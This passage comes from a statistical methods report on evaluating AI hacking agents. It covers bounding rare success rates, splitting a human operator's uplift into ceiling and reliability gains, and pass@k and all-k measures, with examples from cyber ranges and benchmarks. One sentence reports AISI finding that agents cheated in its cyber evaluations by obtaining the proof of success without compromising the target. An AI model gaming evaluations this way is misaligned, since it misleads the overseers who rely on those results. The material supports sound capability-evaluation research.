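The milestone estimate was below the observed rate on all ten tasks, and on seven the observed rate lay outside the method's margin of error. When the researchers counted only attempts that passed every milestone in the prescribed order, that was true of only one task. So the arithmetic works, but the estimates are too low because agents also succeed by routes the milestones leave out. This problem is probably worse for intrusions than for Højmark and colleagues' tasks, because many targets have several ways in. The last row is the most worrying for a "never" claim, because an evaluator with a 1% threshold and an estimate of 0.1% would have concluded that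 the agent couldn't do the task, yet it succeeded in three of 100 attempts.

Expert best-of-N was worse. Its estimates bore little relation to the real rates and were too low for every task, because each step adds at least 1 bit even when almost any action would do. The agent nearly always completes the doubling task, but the table gives an estimate of 0.4%, or 2⁻⁸, which is the result of eight steps with a first-place pick at each. Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula could convert bits into rates, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can raise its total to that of a hard one without making the task any harder. Bits may still be useful as a rough record of how much an operator steered the agent. Phuong and colleagues also had a method based on a single human-written solution, but *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* dismisses its estimate as a lower bound that could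 be orders of magnitude too low.

All of these methods tend to give estimates that are too low, so they are more useful for rejecting a "never" than for supporting one. If a milestone estimate is above the threshold, the direct rate probably is too, but an estimate below the threshold is only weak evidence that the direct rate is also below it.

A few dozen failed milestone attempts can produce a very low upper bound on an agent's chance of completing a task. On one four-milestone task, Phuong and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra ten times from each prepared state, and neither model passed any step. They reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 for completing the whole task. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give a bound of about 9% at the same 97.5% level. The milestone bound is lower because it is the product of four small numbers, and multiplying them is valid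 only if the agent has to pass all four steps and does no better from states it reaches by itself.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed this record and found that its meaning depends on what the agent loses when it fails. They asked how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The answer is 185 if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps each step it has passed. For example, an agent with a 10% chance at each of four steps and 100 step attempts finishes less than 1% of the time if it starts over after each failure, because it needs four successes in a row. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes and finishes about 99% of the time. A fair trial resets the target after every failed attempt, so it measures an agent that starts over, whereas a real intruder who keeps access to a machine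 after a failed step is closer to one that keeps its progress.

### When the rate really is zero

Statisticians use the term "structural zero" for an event that cannot occur, as distinct from one that happened not to occur in a sample. In these trials, a structural zero arises when the set-up makes success impossible, for example because a tool is missing, a network route is blocked or the agent cannot operate an interface. The competition agent that needed a graphical display its environment lacked could not have succeeded, at least with the approach it had chosen. More attempts would not have helped, but a small repair might have changed the result at once.

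The two kinds of zero call for different next steps, but the number of failures is the same for both. The most direct way to tell them apart is to fix the suspected obstacle and run the agent alone again. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, recommends first checking that the model reliably follows instructions, uses the format its tools expect and makes a reasonable attempt at the goal. An agent that fails this check may be unable to operate its tools. If several versions of the model or its software exist, METR recommends testing the strongest.

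Transcripts of the failed attempts help to tell the cases apart. If every attempt ends at the same command with the same error, the evaluator should suspect the set-up. If the attempts fail in different places and some come close to the end, the rate is probably small but real, and more attempts are worth the money. Expert best-of-N runs also help. If an expert gets the agent to the end by choosing only among its own suggestions, the agent was capable of every step, so its rate is above zero, however small.

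Transcripts also show when a failure is uninformative. Mythos Preview's early failures at Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, were weak evidence about its skill with those systems because, as AISI noted, the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range.

Transcripts of successes need the same reading, because a single success takes a target out of the "never" class. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent obtained the proof of success without compromising the target, the attempt should not count. Even a careful reading of 20 failures leaves the upper bound on the success rate at 14%, because a transcript can't show what the agent would have done on a sixtieth attempt.

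### "Never" has a date

AISI's range The Last Ones shows how quickly a finding that models never succeed can become outdated. Before April 2026 no model had completed all 32 steps, but the evidence for each model was thin. At the full budget of 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten attempts each, and four other models had five each. Five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate of 45%. The 40 failures together are stronger evidence, bounding the average success rate across the six models at about 7%.

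| Reported | Model | Completed The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Best publicly released model | 7 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |

Small samples limit what the table can show about the change from one row to the next. If both Mythos Preview checkpoints had the same 45% success rate, counts at least as far apart as 3 and 6 would turn up about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5's first reported result was 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, so the two models made nearly the same progress. Only one of them has a recorded success, but ten attempts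 each are too few to show that their success rates differ.

The token budget affects both whether a run succeeds and how many failures an evaluator can count. AISI gave some of the older models 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but continued only five of those runs to 100 million. The other ten provide little evidence about the success rate at 100 million, and an evaluator who counted all 15 would report a bound of 18% instead of 45%. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still improving near the 100 million limit, and expects further gains from more tokens. On the harder Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security, so a cap of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they finished.

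Even experts have wrongly predicted that agents would fail. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and, unlike with The Last Ones, planted no route to compromise in it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it 12 times in a row. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling these results "a floor, not a ceiling". We can't bound GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from its failures on the same range without knowing how many attempts it had.

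A claim that an agent never compromises a target alone needs to specify the month, model version, budget and number of attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in Elite, the hardest tier of the FrontierCyber benchmark. An operator who helped either model solve an Elite challenge that month might have raised its ceiling. An evaluator who repeats the trial with a later model has to run the agent alone on those challenges again before making the same claim.

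## Splitting the operator's gain target by target

Once an evaluator has decided which targets the agent never compromises alone, splitting the operator's gain is a matter of arithmetic. For every target, the evaluator writes down the agent-alone rate p, the team rate q and the difference q − p. Adding up the differences over the never-solved targets and dividing by the number of all targets, N, gives the ceiling part of the gain. Doing the same for the remaining targets gives the reliability part:

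mean gain = (sum of q − p over never-solved targets) ÷ N + (sum of q − p over the other targets) ÷ N

Dividing each sum by the size of its own group instead would give the average gain within that group. This is also worth reporting, but the two averages would not add up to the mean gain.

In the ten-target example, operator A raises six targets by 25 points each, so the reliability part is 6 × 25 ÷ 10 = 15 points and the ceiling part is zero. Operator B raises the four never-solved targets by 37.5 points each, so the ceiling part is 4 × 37.5 ÷ 10 = 15 points and the reliability part is zero.

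### Targets where the team does worse

Real operators will rarely be as clear-cut as A and B. Suppose operator C works with the agent on five other targets, and the evaluator knows all the rates exactly.

| Target | Agent alone (p) | With operator C (q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 2 | 4% | 24% | +20 |
| 3 | 12% | 42% | +30 |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | −20 |

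With a threshold of 5%, targets 1 and 2 count as never-solved and contribute (30 + 20) ÷ 5 = 10 points of ceiling gain. Targets 3 and 4 contribute 10 points of reliability gain, and target 5 subtracts 4, for a mean gain of 16 points. The evaluator should report the 4-point loss on its own line. Netting it against the reliability gain would leave 6 points and hide that C hinders the agent on a target the agent nearly always compromises. An attacker who knew this would let the agent work alone on target 5 and gain 20 points instead of 16.

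Some of the losses in real data will be noise. If the agent compromises a target half the time, the operator has no effect, and each arm has ten attempts, the team will do worse than the agent alone in 41% of comparisons. Averaged over many such targets, the evaluator would report about 9 points of gain and 9 points of loss, all due to chance. A reported loss is therefore informative only if it is clearly larger than chance would produce, or if the same targets show a loss in a fresh set of attempts.

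A plot of q against p shows the whole pattern at once. Medical researchers use the same kind of plot, called a L'Abbé plot, to compare many trials of a treatment. *Effect Model Law* traces it to a 1987 recommendation by L'Abbé, Detsky and O'Rourke. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* explains that the horizontal axis shows the risk without treatment, the vertical axis shows the risk with it, and points on the diagonal mean no effect. A helpful treatment usually puts points below the diagonal because the event in medicine is usually something bad, but here the event is a compromise, so a helpful operator puts points above it.

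Ceiling gains appear as points up the left edge of the plot, where p is close to zero. Reliability gains appear further right, above the diagonal, and losses below it. Operator A's six easier targets are at 50% across and 75% up, and the four harder ones are at the origin. Operator B's six easier targets are on the diagonal, and the four harder ones are on the left edge at 37.5%.

### How an operator who does nothing can seem to raise the ceiling

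The calculation gives wrong results if the evaluator uses the same attempts to classify the targets and to estimate p. Suppose the agent compromises a target in 10% of attempts with or without the operator (p = q = 0.1), and each arm has ten attempts.

The agent fails all ten attempts 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The evaluator then labels the target never-solved and records an agent-alone rate of 0%, while the team still succeeds in 10% of its attempts on average. This apparent 10-point gain adds 3.5 points to the ceiling part when averaged over all cases. In the other 65% of cases, the agent succeeds at least once, and its recorded rate averages 15.4% because the runs with no successes are excluded. The team still averages 10%, so the operator seems to lower the success rate by 5.4 points in these cases, which subtracts 3.5 points from the reliability part when averaged over all cases.

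The two errors cancel, and the mean gain is correctly zero. An evaluator who checks only the mean will not notice anything wrong.

The bias also affects operators who do help. If the operator raises the rate on this target from 10% to 20%, the whole 10-point gain is in reliability. The procedure above would on average put 7 of those points in the ceiling part and 3 in the reliability part.

When the operator has no effect, the false ceiling gain on a target averages p × (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of agent-alone attempts. It is largest when p = 1/(n + 1). With ten attempts, that is a rate of about 9%, and the 3.5 points above are close to the maximum. The maximum is 10.5 points with three attempts, 6.7 with five, and 1.2 with 30.

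Economists face a similar problem when they study whether a programme helps the people who would do worst without it. They sort participants by how well each would be expected to do without the programme. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that estimating this expectation from the experiment's own outcomes can cause substantial bias. An evaluator who sorts targets by the agent's results in the same trial does much the same thing.

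*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the effect can be, in a study of whether language models that train on their own answers learn to solve new maths problems. A common test counts a problem as gained if the original model never solved it in a set number of samples and the trained model solves it at least once. Xu and colleagues applied this test to two runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without any further training between them. Each run took 128 samples per problem. The model appeared to gain 7 of the 25 competition problems it had missed in the first run, but it had solved each of the seven by chance, in only one of the 128 samples.

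Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven false gains in that comparison. But Xu and colleagues had eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which allowed 110 such comparisons. Across all of them, the two-success rule still showed false gains on 5.8% of the problems the model had missed, and on 13.6% in the worst comparison. The rate fell close to zero only when they required five successes.

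An evaluator of hacking agents can borrow the method by making a second batch of agent-alone attempts, treating it as the team arm, and running the entire split on it. Any ceiling gain that appears is an artefact, and an operator's ceiling gain has to be clearly larger than this artefact to count as real.

### Keeping classification and estimation apart

The cleanest remedy is to classify the targets with one set of agent-alone attempts and estimate p with another. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of such methods, traces the idea back to at least 1975. It also notes that researchers can make the selection as informally as they like, because it doesn't use the second set of data. The table applies this method to the target that the agent compromises 10% of the time, with a threshold of 5%. Each cell gives the average ceiling part, then the average reliability part, in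 points.

| Agent-alone attempts | Operator with no effect | Operator who raises the rate to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten for both purposes | +3.5, −3.5 | +7.0, +3.0 |
| Five to classify, another five to estimate | 0, 0 | +5.9, +4.1 |
| 59 to classify, another ten to estimate | 0, 0 | 0, +10 |
| Correct answer | 0, 0 | 0, +10 |

Splitting ten attempts into two halves removes the false gains and losses, but the evaluator can still misclassify the target. This happens more often (59% of the time instead of 35%) because the evaluator has only five attempts to classify it with. More than half of a real gain is therefore still counted in the wrong part. The method in the third row works much better.

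Splitting also makes the estimates less precise. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of the same bias in experiments that pick the best of several options, recommends a partial fix called cross-fitting. The evaluator classifies with one half of the attempts and estimates with the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Both splitting and cross-fitting require at least two attempts per target.

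### Shrinking the estimates

If extra attempts are too expensive, a statistical model can correct the estimates instead. An agent that succeeds in 0 of 10 attempts on a target was usually somewhat unlucky as well as weak, and the evaluator can use its results on the other targets to judge how far to adjust for that. The beta-binomial model assumes that the agent's success rates across targets follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. It also assumes that the number of successes on each target follows a binomial distribution with that target's own rate.

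*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) sets out the calculation for language models that attempt 57 maths problems several times each. It first finds the values of a and b that make the results on all the problems together most likely. A problem with u successes in m attempts then has an estimated rate of

(a + u) ÷ (a + b + m)

Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, an average success rate of 25%. A target with no successes in ten attempts gets an estimate of 0.5 ÷ 12, or 4.2%, instead of 0%. One success gives 12.5% instead of 10%, and ten successes give 87.5% instead of 100%. If the model is right and the operator has no effect, the team will also average a 4.2% success rate on targets where the agent alone had no successes, so the false ceiling gain disappears. The team's rates don't need the same adjustment for this purpose, because the team's attempts weren't used to classify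 the targets.

The model also gives the uncertainty in each classification. With these values, a target with ten failures has about a 72% chance of having a true success rate below 5%. Reporting that probability is more honest than calling the target never-solved.

The correction is only as accurate as the fitted curve. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models on 99 programming problems, five times each under each of two sets of instructions. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so the fitted curves put most of their weight near 0 and 1. For GPT-4.1 the fitted values were a = 0.17 and b = 0.11. With those values, ten failures in ten runs would give an estimated success rate of 1.7% instead of 4.2%. Zhou and colleagues warn that fits of this shape are sensitive to the estimated spread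 of the success rates. With ten or twenty targets, that spread will be very uncertain. The fitted curve will also give a small positive rate to a target that the agent cannot compromise, which slightly understates the operator's ceiling gain there.

### Moving the threshold

The evaluator should repeat the split at several thresholds, because the choice of threshold can change the category of targets with low but real success rates. For operator C, the ceiling part ranges from about a third of the mean gain to all of it, depending on the threshold.

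| Threshold | Ceiling gain | Reliability gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 14 | −4 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | −4 |
| 15% | 16 | 4 | −4 |

For operators A and B, every threshold between 0% and 50% gives the same split, because the agent's rates in that example are either 0% or 50%. A claim that an operator mostly raises the ceiling is safe if it holds at every threshold an attacker might plausibly care about. If it doesn't, as with C, the evaluator should publish the whole table.

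Xu and colleagues avoid thresholds. They pooled all eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 samples per problem, and compared each trained model with this baseline one problem at a time. They used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce so many of the successes on one side, and controlled the share of false alarms across all the tests. The procedure found no significant differences when they applied it to fresh results from the untrained model.

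Cheap agent-alone attempts make the same test more sensitive. If both arms have ten attempts and the agent never succeeds, the team needs at least four successes for the difference to reach the usual 5% significance level on that target. If the agent has failed 59 times, two successes in five team attempts are enough, since that result would have a 0.5% probability if the operator made no difference. An evaluator with many targets needs stricter levels than these.

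This approach can still fail to show whether operators raise the ceiling. Xu and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model had rarely or never solved, while training on its own answers improved results on at most two. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems that the original model had never solved in 1,408 samples. A trial of operators with only ten never-solved targets may also be inconclusive.

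### Resampling targets as well as attempts

A split without error bars is easy to over-read. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which measures how much a result would vary by drawing new datasets from the one at hand. Zhou and colleagues describe a version with two levels, which adapts to the operator's gain as follows:

1. Draw N targets at random from the N in the set, allowing repeats. Use the same draw for both arms.
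2. For each target drawn, redraw its attempts at random, again allowing repeats, separately for the agent alone and for the team.
3. Classify the targets again and recalculate the ceiling part, the reliability part and the losses.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each part.

If the evaluator classified with one set of attempts and estimated with another, step 2 has to redraw the two sets separately. Resampling also understates the uncertainty for a target that failed all ten attempts, because every replicate contains only failures and puts its success rate at zero. Drawing the target's rate from the beta-binomial model instead, then simulating ten attempts at that rate, restores this uncertainty.

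Step 1 is needed for a claim about what operators add on targets like these, but resampling attempts alone is right for a claim about these ten targets. Two studies of hacking agents made opposite choices. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) resampled only the attempts because every experiment used the same tasks. *BountyBench* (2025) also resampled the software projects and their vulnerabilities, so its intervals show the range to expect from another set of similar tasks.

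The difference can be large. In the ten-target example, suppose the evaluator knows every rate exactly, so the attempts add no uncertainty. Redrawing ten targets will usually give between one and seven never-solved ones instead of four, and operator B's ceiling gain of 15 points then has a 95% range of about 4 to 26 points. In Zhou and colleagues' data, treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. In their simulations, such intervals contained the true value only 60% to 72% of the time, compared with about 95% for the two-level bootstrap. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) likewise found that intervals for agents that operate ordinary software were too narrow when scenarios were not resampled.

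If several operators took part and the claim is about operators in general, the evaluator should resample the operators as well.

More attempts per target do little to narrow these ranges. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would shrink the interval around an average score by 14% for the median model in their study, and by 23% at most. Evaluators who only want the average should therefore spend their money on new targets. But splitting the gain requires repeated attempts, because without them evaluators can't tell which targets belong in which part.

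### The choice of targets sets the split

Operators A and B gain 15 points each because the set contains six easier targets and four harder ones. With eight easier and two harder targets, the same two people would gain 20 points and 7.5 points. With two easier and eight harder, they would gain 5 and 30. It therefore helps to also report the average gain within each group, which stays at 25 points for A on easier targets and 37.5 for B on harder ones whatever the mix.

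In general, the difference between two systems on a benchmark is their difference at each level of difficulty, weighted by how many test items lie at that level (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*). Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the items in 25 AI benchmarks. In ten of these, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. They argue that an even spread is the neutral choice when the evaluator has no information about which difficulties matter. An evaluator who has such information, such as how well the organisations at risk defend themselves, should match the targets to it.

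Gaps in target difficulty cause a different problem. Sun and colleagues prove that if a gain is confined to a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, then in the worst case no number of repeated runs can detect it. Suppose the agent compromises some targets 90% of the time and the rest are far beyond both the agent and the team. An operator who helps most on targets just out of the agent's reach will seem to add almost nothing. The remedy is to add targets of intermediate difficulty, since more attempts on the existing ones will not show the gain.

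### Seven services and three systems

*APT-Agent* reports the kind of per-target results that the split requires. It tested three systems on Metasploitable 2, the practice machine that Lovelace and colleagues also used. It treated seven services on the machine as separate targets, including a web server, a database and a file-sharing service. Each system made ten runs per service, and a run succeeded if the system retrieved a particular file. All three systems used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

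| System | Does a person take part? | Successes in 70 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT-Agent | No | 59 | 84% |
| Script Kiddie | No | 34 | 49% |
| PentestGPT | Yes | 13 | 19% |

APT-Agent succeeded in all ten runs on a file-transfer service, nine on each of three other services, eight on another, and seven on each of the web server and a chat server. Chance alone could produce differences this large if its true success rate were 84% on every service, so they don't show which services are harder for it. PentestGPT failed all ten runs on each of the web server, the chat server and the file-sharing service. Script Kiddie succeeded at most twice on each of the web server and two remote-login services, so at least 28 of its 34 successes came from the remaining four services. Two of those four could account for at most 20, so at least eight came from the chat server and the file-sharing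 service, where PentestGPT had none in 20 runs.

The study has no arm in which PentestGPT works without a person, so there is no p to compare with its q, and we can't conclude that the person made things worse. The result of the split depends entirely on what we substitute for the missing arm.

| Stand-in for the agent alone | Mean gain from the operator | How the gain splits |
|---|---|---|
| APT-Agent | −65.7 points | All lost reliability, since APT-Agent never fell below 7 in 10 |
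| Script Kiddie | −30.0 points | At least 11 points of lost reliability from two services |
| PentestGPT with nobody to run its commands | +18.6 points | All ceiling gain, since it cannot act alone |

None of the three rows measures an operator's contribution. The first two compare different software, and the third shows the false ceiling gain that appears whenever an agent cannot run its own commands.

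The rules left the person little to contribute. The operator could copy and paste and write simple prompts that followed directly from PentestGPT's own feedback, but could not add expert knowledge. Following earlier work, the researchers also counted a run as a failure if it needed more than three human interventions, but they do not define an intervention. If copying a command counted as one, PentestGPT would have had to finish within three commands, while APT-Agent averaged 4.6 to 17.3 rounds per run, depending on the service. That limit alone could account for many of the zeros.

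An evaluator can reasonably cap interventions if they state the cap and report q as the rate under it. If they treat q as what operators can achieve, the cap distorts the split between ceiling and reliability gains. Difficult targets probably need the most help, so the cap will tend to turn successes into failures on targets the agent cannot compromise alone, which would hide ceiling gains more than reliability gains. An evaluator can avoid this by letting each run continue past the cap and recording how many interventions it had used when it succeeded.

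The definition of the target matters too. On "Metasploitable 2", PentestGPT with an operator had a success rate of 19% in *APT-Agent*, while the older PentestGPT that Lovelace and colleagues ran succeeded in all five runs. They accepted any way into the machine, whereas each run in *APT-Agent* targeted a single service. The model and the limits on the operator's role also differed.

APT-Agent failed 11 of its 70 runs, so an operator working with it on these services could raise its success rate by at most 16 percentage points. All of that gain would be in reliability, because the agent succeeded at least seven times on every service. Some of the gain would need no skill. In two failures on a remote-login service, the agent had gained access but its software did not connect to the session it had opened. A restart or a small repair might have fixed this.

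That conclusion holds only for GPT-4o. The researchers also tried GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama3-7B, which consistently failed, and left them out of the main tests. If the agent had used either model, all seven services might well have counted as never-solved.

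## Measuring at least one success and success every time over repeated attempts

The split between ceiling and reliability gains describes a single attempt, but many attackers can make several. Two measures cover repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts on a target succeeds. The all-k rate, written pass^k in the literature, is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent compromises a target with probability p on each independent attempt, then

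pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all-k rate = p^k

For each target, the evaluator calculates pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and the all-k rate, the probability that all k attempts succeed, then averages each over the targets. An operator who raises the ceiling mainly changes pass@k, and one who raises reliability mainly changes the all-k rate.

### Origins in code generation and customer service

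Pass@k comes from research on systems that write code, where automatic tests can easily check many candidate programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) had a system translate line-by-line descriptions into working programs. It succeeded on 25.6% with its top-ranked translation and on 44.7% when it could compile up to 100 candidates. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, adopted the measure for Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies the same measure to attempts to get past a model's safeguards, counting a prompt as successful if any of k tries works.

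The all-k rate comes from customer service, where customers won't wait through repeated attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had one language model play a customer, for example someone returning an order, and another play the shop's agent. The agent passed only if it left the shop's database in exactly the right state and told the customer everything necessary. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its all-8 rate was about 25%. Some newer agent benchmarks, such as *T1-Bench* (2026), report both measures.

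### The ten-target example over five attempts

In the ten-target example, operator A helps only on the six easier targets, and operator B helps only on the four that the agent never compromises alone.

| Measure | Agent alone | With operator A | With operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pass@5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| All-5 rate | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Operator A barely changes pass@5 on an easier target, because the agent alone already has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But A raises the all-5 rate, the chance that all five attempts succeed, from 3% to 24%. Operator B raises pass@5 on each hard target from zero to 90%, but the all-5 rate there is still below 1% because the team succeeds in only 37.5% of attempts.

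The choice of k affects what counts as a ceiling gain. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of targets with a success rate above zero, which is 60% for the agent alone and with A, and 100% with B. At k = 5, a target with a 2% success rate has a pass@5 of only about 10%, so an operator who raises that rate will appear to raise the ceiling even though the agent alone sometimes succeeds. The most useful k is the number of attempts the attacker could make, and the threshold for "never" is based on the same number.

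Neither measure can be calculated from the mean success rate alone, because the mean doesn't show how success rates vary across targets. Repeated attempts don't help on a target that the agent cannot compromise, and long runs of success are likely on one that it nearly always compromises. For the agent alone, a mean of 0.30 would give a pass@5 of 0.83 and an all-5 rate of 0.002, while the true values are 0.58 and 0.02. A mean of 0.45 would give both operators a pass@5 of 0.95 and an all-5 rate of 0.02, which is badly wrong for A.

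The published results show the same effect. If Codex had solved every problem with the same 28.8% probability, 100 samples would have solved practically all the problems instead of 70.2%. If GPT-4o had passed every retail task with the same 61% probability, it would have passed all eight attempts on about 2% of the tasks instead of 25%. GPT-4o must therefore have passed some of those tasks almost every time and others rarely.

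### Estimating both measures from counts

Suppose the agent succeeds c times in n attempts on a target. Yao and colleagues give unbiased estimates of both measures, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-k rate ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) contains a short proof of the pass@k formula. Any k of the n attempts are a fair sample of k attempts. Of the C(n, k) possible groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the formula is the share of groups with at least one success. With one success in ten attempts, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five include the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

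Putting the observed success rate c/n straight into the definitions makes the all-k rate too high on average and pass@k too low, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) note in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. Schmid (2025) uses this shortcut for the all-k rate in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, an explainer for developers. The error is small with many attempts. With 70 successes in 100, the shortcut gives an all-3 rate of 34.3%, compared with 33.9% from the unbiased formula. With seven successes in ten, the figures are 34.3% and 29.2%. For a target with a true success rate of 50% and ten attempts, the shortcut's all-5 estimate averages 6.7%, when the true all-5 rate is 3.1%. Using the mean success rate over targets causes errors in the opposite direction, so an evaluator cannot assume that a shortcut is conservative.

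The formulas also require n independent attempts at the whole task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises treating the test cases of one program as separate attempts. An evaluator of hacking agents would make the same mistake by counting each step of one intrusion as an attempt.

When n equals k, the pass@k estimate can only be 0 or 1, and a 0 can be misleading. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems that a model failed to solve in 128 samples, so their estimated pass@128 was 0. Another 128 samples per problem solved about 19% of them, and a check with 1,280 samples per problem gave 19.5%. An operator who did nothing would appear to raise the ceiling on those problems, for the same reason that Xu and colleagues' study found false gains.

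*Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k. In that case, the evaluator has to model how success rates vary across targets, for example with the beta-binomial model from the previous section. With that section's fitted values (a = 0.5 and b = 1.5), a target with ten failures in ten attempts has a 17% chance of at least one success in the next five attempts, and 57% in the next 50.

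Tironi and colleagues tested a more flexible version, which combines up to four beta distributions, on three collections of maths and science questions, using 80 recorded attempts per question as the reference. With only five attempts per question and k = 60, the shortcut was off by 13 to 15 points on average, and their model by 1 to 7 points. They still recommend the unbiased formulas whenever n is at least k. With 30 questions and five attempts each, the model's 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, and they would probably not be much narrower in a trial with ten or twenty targets.

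Even the unbiased estimates are noisy. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives exact formulas for how much they vary between repetitions of an experiment. With ten attempts per target in each arm of the ten-target example, operator B's 36-point gain in pass@5 has a standard error of about 4 points, so it would be easy to detect. Operator A's 12-point gain in the all-5 rate has a standard error of about 6 points, while A's 15-point gain in the mean rate has a standard error of 5, so the mean over the easier targets is a better way to detect A's help. The all-k rate is more useful for showing how much that help matters to an attacker who needs every attempt to succeed.

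### How many attempts an operator is worth

If an attacker needs only one success, the evaluator can express an operator's contribution as a number of extra attempts. One attempt by the team fails with probability 1 − q, and m attempts by the agent alone all fail with probability (1 − p)^m. The two are equally good when these probabilities are equal, which gives

m = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

When an operator raises the success rate from 50% to 75%, m is 2. When the operator raises it to 37.5%, m is about 23 from a starting rate of 2%, about 47 from 1%, and about 470 from 0.1%. For a fixed team rate, m grows without limit as the agent's solo rate p approaches zero. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of team attempts, so at rates of 2% alone and 37.5% with the operator, ten team attempts have the same chance of at least one success as about 233 attempts by the agent alone.

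The previous section introduced operator C, who helps on four targets and gets in the way on a fifth.

| Target | Agent alone (p) | With operator C (q) | Agent attempts worth one with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | No number is enough |
| 2 | 4% | 24% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 12% | 42% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 0.5 |

C adds 20 points on both target 2 and target 4, but an attacker without C needs about seven attempts to match it on target 2 and only about two on target 4. Over the five targets, C raises the mean success rate by 16 points and pass@5 from 0.53 to 0.90. The all-5 rate falls from 0.12 to 0.07, mostly because the all-5 rate on target 5 drops from 59% to 17%, so an attacker who needs every attempt to succeed would do better without C.

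The evaluator has to do this calculation separately for each target. Putting the means from the ten-target example (0.30 and 0.45) into the formula gives 1.7 attempts for both operators, but the correct answers are two attempts for A on the easier targets and no finite number for B on the hard ones.

For never-solved targets, the evaluator knows only an upper bound on p, so the formula gives a lower bound on m. After n straight failures by the agent alone, m is at least n × ln(1 − q) / ln 0.05, at the same 95% level as before. If q is 37.5%, ten failures show only that the operator is worth at least 1.6 attempts. With 59 failures the figure is about 9, and with 299 it is about 47. "Worth at least nine attempts" is a more useful statement than "never solved alone", because the reader can compare it with what an attacker can afford. At the $168 median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, 23 attempts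 would cost about $3,900. (The bound treats q as known, which it won't be after a handful of team attempts.)

A real attacker may need fewer attempts than the formula suggests, for two reasons. A trial resets everything between attempts, whereas an attacker can use notes from each failure in the next attempt. The best settings for the agent also depend on the number of attempts. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and Chen and colleagues found that a small version of Codex did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one sample and 0.8 when it had 100. An evaluator who tunes the agent for a single attempt will understate what it can do in fifty.

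### Attackers who can retry and attackers whom a failure exposes

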